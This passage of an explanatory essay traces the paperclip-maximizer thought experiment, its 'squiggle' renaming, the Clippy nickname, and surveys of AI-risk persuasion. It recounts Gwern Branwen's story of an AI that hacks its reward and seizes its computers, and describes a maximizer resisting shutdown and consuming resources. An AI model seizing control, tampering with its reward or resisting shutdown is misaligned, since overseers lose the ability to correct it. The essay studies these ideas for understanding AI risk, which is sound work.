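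Hibbard replied that people largely agree on what counts as a human, so a capable AI rewarded for matching their judgements would learn to agree with them. By 2004, he had replaced fixed recognition with an AI that kept learning from people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that wants to hear agreement might fill space with molecular speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard was right that more feedback would rule out many bad rules, including the one about smiley faces if the examples included them. But people can't correct an AI on examples that appear only after it is powerful enough to ignore their corrections.

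LessWrong's article lists the smiling faces among goals that stand in for human welfare, which makes them an outer failure, because the makers wanted happiness but trained for smiles. Yudkowsky's 2006 argument is closer to inner failure. Even if smiles were the right target, the AI could learn something else from correctly labelled pictures. So he had the idea by then, but the term "inner alignment" only entered the field in 2019, and he didn't use it on the podcast in 2018.

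In 2003, Yudkowsky most likely already thought of paperclips as a pointless goal that an AI might end up with, and never as an order it carried out. He may well have pictured them as molecules, but nothing written at the time confirms this. Even if something did, it would show only what Yudkowsky meant. Bostrom published the example as part of his own argument and was free to set it in a factory.

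### A new name for the article

LessWrong editors adopted the correction in the title of their article. In September 2020, the article was still titled "Paperclip Maximizer", and its opening contained nothing about Yudkowsky's intentions. A bibliography lists the article as LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizers* (2022), which has the old wording. By 5 April 2023, the title was "Squiggle Maximizer (formerly 'Paperclip maximizer')". If the bibliography's date is right, the title probably changed in 2022 or early 2023.

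The editors also added a historical note, which at first stated as fact that "the originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure". A later edit changed "the originally intended lesson was" to "Yudkowsky has since stated the originally intended lesson was". The second wording is the accurate one, since the evidence for his intention is mostly his own later statements.

The rewrite was inconsistent. The new opening defines the AI's goal as "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles", but further down the AI still has the "one simple goal of maximizing the number of paperclips". The April 2023 version also lacks the old sentence explaining the nickname Clippy, a name that makes little sense for an AI that makes squiggles.

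Some readers disliked the new name. One argued in the comments that an AI that makes ordinary paperclips isn't a squiggle maximizer, so the two names belong to different ideas despite their shared history. Another asked whether every AI with an inner failure was supposed to maximize squiggles. Yudkowsky estimated the following year that most would not. A comment under his own *Paperclip maximizer* had suggested a looser definition that avoids the problem, in which a "paperclip maximizer" is an AI whose goal is not very close to what people want, even if that goal is less comprehensible than paperclips.

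### What the factory version gets right

No77e, who had come across the paperclip story in Bostrom's book and in popular introductions to AI risk, couldn't see what was wrong with it. One reply in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* defended part of the usual lesson, that people have to be extremely precise if an AI will do exactly what they tell it. Otherwise it will optimize whatever measure they chose until the measure no longer tracks what they cared about. This is true whatever Yudkowsky meant in 2003. Even if developers learned to give an AI exactly the goal they chose, they would still have to choose a good one.

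The same discussion included a better objection to the factory story, that nobody is likely to build an AI to maximize paperclips. People who rightly dismiss the story might then dismiss the danger too. One commenter thought developers were more likely to make this kind of mistake with a goal like "happiness", as in Hibbard's proposal. Another wondered why Yudkowsky had waited a decade to complain about such a popular misreading, and why he had done it in an unclear tweet. He had complained on the podcast almost five years earlier, when the book had already been out for more than three years.

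Yudkowsky's complaint applies most strongly to the idea that a more careful request would be enough. An AI with an inner failure might understand even the most careful request and ignore it. The factory version obscures this possibility because its AI seems to have misunderstood the instructions. An AI whose final goal is paperclips could know that the owner only wanted to sell some stationery and still keep making paperclips. Rhizome asks how an AI that sophisticated could "still remain incapable of interpreting the intentions of its creators", but the AI needn't be incapable of this.

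## What people hear when a dangerous AI is called Clippy

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is about an AI that knows exactly what its makers intended and ignores it. The title parodies the message that Microsoft's Clippy showed people typing a letter. The AI comes to think of itself as Clippy, but it gets the name from reading about paperclip maximizers.

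### A bet on being Clippy

A researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, trains an AI named HQU on a huge range of tasks, from playing games to predicting the next word of a web page. Training makes HQU better at earning the reward for each task. During one run, it becomes able to think of itself as an agent in the world. It realises that the reward is software too, like the programs it has already learned to manipulate.

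HQU then reads an old web page about AIs that behave well at first and later pursue an arbitrary goal, such as making lots of paperclips. The page is a dialogue with an evil AI named "Clippy". It was still in the training text because the censors' list of politically sensitive terms apparently did not include "paperclip". To predict Clippy's next words, HQU has to work out what Clippy wants and how it came to want that, and Clippy's situation matches its own. The dialogue is fiction, but people often write fiction about real things, so HQU puts the probability that it is itself a Clippy at about 0.001%.

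Later, while reading a review of a game about paperclips, HQU imagines how Clippy's story would end. Clippy seizes the computers, sets its own reward far higher and makes sure that nobody can ever interrupt them. HQU weighs that prize by the chance of winning it:

expected reward = probability of being Clippy × reward if it is Clippy

At one chance in 100,000, the bet is worth taking if the reward is more than 100,000 times what HQU gives up by trying. An AI that can set its own reward can make it any size. User:Clippy's contract for 10²⁰ kilograms of paperclips relied on the same arithmetic.

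HQU's choices begin to shift towards what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack computers. It notices the shift and treats it as evidence that it is Clippy, since Clippy would be more likely to act this way. The probability reaches 0.1% and keeps rising by "1 log odds per wallclock hour". If Branwen means natural logarithms, HQU will reach even odds in about seven hours. A more careful reasoner would discount this evidence, because HQU acts like Clippy partly because it has been imagining Clippy. But the mistake hardly matters to anyone else, since an AI that acts like Clippy for long enough is as dangerous as one that is Clippy.

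HQU wants reward and has no interest in paperclips, which shows that by 2022 a writer could call an AI Clippy without giving it the goal of making paperclips. HQU understands that people would regard its plan as cheating, but it "just doesn't care". Branwen wrote the story to show how an AI might suddenly become powerful using only known kinds of machine learning, but it is fiction and gives no evidence that reading about Clippy would make a real AI dangerous.

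### A threat and a mascot

The comedian Michael Ian Black used the name just as loosely in *Clippy Wants You Dead*, an essay he posted on 24 November 2026. He wonders whether recent failures at airlines, banks and government agencies were caused by an AI probing for weaknesses, though he doesn't think this is the most likely explanation. "Clippy" appears only in the title, and the essay never mentions paperclips or Microsoft, so Black evidently trusted readers to get the reference. The title also implies that Clippy wants to kill people, whereas a paperclip maximizer would kill them only because they are in the way or made of useful atoms.

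Fifteen months earlier, Clippy had become the mascot of a protest against technology companies. On 7 August 2025, Louis Rossmann, a YouTuber who campaigns for people's right to repair their own devices, asked viewers to change their profile pictures to Microsoft's Clippy. According to *Clippy PFP Movement / Change Your Profile Picture to Clippy* (Hamilton, 2025), Rossmann begins the video with an allegation that Meta tracked when teenage girls deleted selfies and then showed them beauty advertisements. By contrast, he says, "Clippy wanted to help." The Daily Dot reported that within five days the video had 2.3 million views and more than 39,000 comments from people with Clippy pictures.

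Rossmann's followers liked Microsoft's Clippy because it never harvested anyone's data and people could turn it off. A blog post titled *Clippy* makes the same case and adds that there was "no malicious intent" behind the assistant. Clippy did track what people were doing in Office to guess what they needed. It didn't share this information, but probably more because of how the software business worked in the 1990s than because of Microsoft's principles.

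Microsoft's Clippy, like the paperclip maximizer, had no malice. Clippy was harmless because it was weak and had an off switch, the feature Rossmann's followers were praising. A powerful paperclip maximizer would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off.

People also kept using the name as an insult. Fortune (2024) reported that Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, called Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot "basically the new Microsoft Clippy", on the grounds that customers got no value from it. Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026) complains that Copilot pops up in Word and Excel with "the same uninvited enthusiasm". When Microsoft revived the character inside Copilot, PC Gamer joked in a headline that it had done so because Clippy was intrusive, missed the context and annoyed people. *Farewell, Mico* (Bishop, 2026) lists Clippy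 among the failed predecessors of another animated character, which Microsoft retired after less than a year. *Hackers hijacked Microsoft's X account for a scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026), about a cryptocurrency fraud, calls Clippy "everyone's least-favorite tech mascot" in its headline.

### What paperclips are for

People who know Clippy as bad software may assume that a dangerous AI of the same name has misunderstood something. Keith Henson, a member of the SL4 mailing list, made a similar assumption about paperclip maximizers in February 2004, though the nickname didn't prompt it. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could spread through space turning everything into paperclips without its distant parts coming into conflict, because they would all keep the same target however much they learned. Henson replied that if the AI thought about what paperclips are used for, it might switch from metal to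 plastic, then move on to report covers, which do a better job, and finally give up on fastening paper and make magnetic media.

Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" He added that anyone who wants something other than paperclips should not build a machine to make paperclips.

Henson's suggestions make sense for a person, who uses paperclips to hold papers together and keep track of the information in them. That person can give up paperclips after finding a better way to store the information. Henson was describing a machine whose final goal is well-kept records, but a paperclip maximizer has no purpose beyond the paperclips themselves. It could know everything about offices and still consider the metal in a floppy disk wasted, because that metal could have been made into paperclips. Yudkowsky's reply explains why learning what paperclips are for wouldn't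 persuade such a mind to give them up, though it doesn't prove that anyone could build one.

Yudkowsky himself identified a stronger version of Henson's objection. He guessed that Henson was thinking of something like a neural network trained by reinforcement, which doesn't keep its knowledge of the world separate from its goals, so learning about paper might change its goals. Today's leading AIs are neural networks, which is a good reason to doubt that a real one would keep a single goal fixed while it learned. But the new goal wouldn't have to be one that people find sensible.

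Henson didn't press the point. He said that even if an AI kept its goals separate, distant copies would have different information. Two copies trying to steer a pair of galaxies past each other might both dodge the same way, like people on a narrow pavement. Yudkowsky suggested that each copy should plan using only the information that both had. The copies would want exactly the same thing, so their problem would be how to achieve it.

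*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a paper about using science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots, turns Henson's view into an argument against the orthogonality thesis. It treats the paperclip maximizer as a machine that fails to see that people didn't intend the goal they gave it. The paper argues that an AI that makes such a trivial mistake may be narrowly powerful but is unlikely to be powerful in general, because general intelligence comes with common sense. The researchers also tried and failed to trick a model with altered versions of the paperclip scenario.

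The argument works well against the factory version if the AI misunderstood an order, but it is much weaker against the orthogonality thesis, because an AI can know what people meant without wanting to do it, as HQU does in Branwen's story. The failed tricks are evidence of how one model responds to written scenarios, and developers train models to respond acceptably. They can't show that every capable AI would respond the same way. They do count against the claim that AIs built like this one are likely to end up with such goals, but only as far as a model's answers show what it would do with real power.

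The name Clippy encourages Henson's assumption, because Microsoft's Clippy did fail through lack of understanding. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman, Persaud and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,148 instances of Clippy memes from five websites and found that the humour relies on a contrast between kinds of intelligence, with Clippy often too good at one kind and hopeless at another, especially at dealing with people. A listener who imagines a paperclip maximizer this way will think its goal is a form of stupidity, which implies that the danger should shrink as AIs get smarter. Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI with a worthless goal instead becomes more dangerous as its understanding improves.

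### A machine that needs more computers

The nickname also makes instrumental convergence harder to understand. It draws attention to paperclips, although the danger comes from subgoals that would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Someone might conclude that we can avoid the danger by never giving an AI a goal involving paperclips.

An example associated with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, avoids this. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, and humanity dies in the process. The entry says the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words.

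A recollection by the engineer Eric Drexler, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, ties Minsky more firmly to a version about chess. Drexler recalls Minsky telling him around 1990 that a baby learns language partly to get a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might similarly turn the resources of the universe into computers. Chess has very roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 200 million times the age of the universe to finish, so a machine whose only goal was perfect chess could nearly always use another computer.

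It is easy to see that Minsky's machine seeks computers as a means, because nobody would think it likes them. In the paperclip story, the means and the end are harder to tell apart, because the metal the AI gathers becomes the paperclips that are its goal. HQU is closer to Minsky's machine, because it seeks control of its computers to protect its reward.

Minsky's examples, mathematical proofs and good chess, are things that people value, so they do little to explain how a highly intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. A story in which somebody asks for a proof also resembles the factory version, because in both an over-literal servant takes a reasonable request too far.

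The Riemann example is also dated. In November 2026 a mathematician working with AI proved the hypothesis, a result Black mentions among his reasons for alarm, and the disaster Minsky imagined did not happen. This doesn't refute Minsky, whose argument concerned a machine with no other goal and the power to take whatever it needed, but chess would probably be a better example now.

In 2016, Yudkowsky used a paperclip maximizer to explain instrumental convergence to Bryan Caplan, who replied only "Agree." Caplan also accepted that AIs are not automatically nice, though he found the rest of Yudkowsky's statement of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge. He rejected the claim that AIs might gain abilities very quickly and leave people far behind. He said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive, which was ten years away.

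He also rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion. He thought "not automatically nice" was a weak reason to worry, since humans aren't automatically nice either. He did think AIs might turn out dangerously "un-nice", but only because many governments would build them that way on purpose, and he found this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

One reader objected that if Caplan agreed a machine could harm people without hating them, then developers could create a dangerous AI by accident, without any hostile government. The reader was right, at least about machines that are powerful enough. Caplan could still have answered that no AI would become that powerful, and this was probably the main disagreement. That answer looks harder to defend today. Black reports that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had passed an internal threshold for AI doing enough of its research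 to roughly double the speed at which its models improve. A speedup of that size is still not the sudden leap that Caplan doubted.

Other readers found the scenario implausible. One called it "silly to worry", because AIs would not compete with humans and could get far more material from dark matter than from our bodies. But a paperclip maximizer would have reason to use both, since every extra paperclip counts, unless taking our atoms would leave it with fewer paperclips overall. Another reader imagined many AIs policing one another, and thought a "monolithic evil paper clipper" would do better to cooperate with them than to risk being switched off. This is a serious objection to the assumption that nobody can stop the machine, but it doesn't count against either thesis, because the AI would be cooperating to make more paperclips.

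None of these readers used the name Clippy, but one still called the machine evil, so people can misread the example without the nickname.

### In favour of the name

The best argument for "Clippy" is that people remember it. Microsoft removed the character from Office almost twenty years ago, and journalists still expect everyone to know it. Technical terms are much less widely known, even among specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many people can apparently accept the idea without knowing the term, so a memorable story might do more good than the correct name.

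The name also suits an AI without malice. Killer robots in films usually hate their victims or want to rule them. A paperclip with cartoon eyes seems incapable of either, and anyone who remembers Microsoft's Clippy knows that a machine can cause trouble without ill will. Giving something so dangerous such a silly name may also help people see how little an AI's goal has to do with its power.

The name "Clippy" is less emotionally neutral than "paperclip maximizer". LessWrong's wiki gives emotional neutrality as a reason for choosing paperclips, and few people have strong feelings about stationery. But many people hated Microsoft's Clippy, and some have since grown fond of it.

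### What the surveys tested

No known study isolates the effect of the nickname, so the arguments for and against it remain untested. Researchers have tested how people respond to other material about AI risk, with mixed results.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

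One of the eleven arguments was a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. How compelling people find an argument is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents, such as the paperclip maximizer. Because the poll varied the whole argument, we can't tell from it whether a different name would have helped.

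Field randomly gave each expert one of four readings, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish that any of the readings had an effect. About one in ten of the people he invited took part, and those already interested in AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

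Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report larger changes. They surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard, and the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from about 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares gave the talk. The survey suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade, but it doesn't show which part of the event persuaded them.

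A simple experiment could test how the nickname affects readers. Researchers could give three groups the same short story and change only the AI's name: "Clippy", "a paperclip maximizer" or a name nobody has heard before. A fourth group could read Minsky's chess version. The researchers would need to ask readers how worried they felt, and also whether the AI had misunderstood its makers, whether it hated people, and whether a different goal would have made it safe. The last three questions would check comprehension, because someone can be frightened by a story they have misunderstood.
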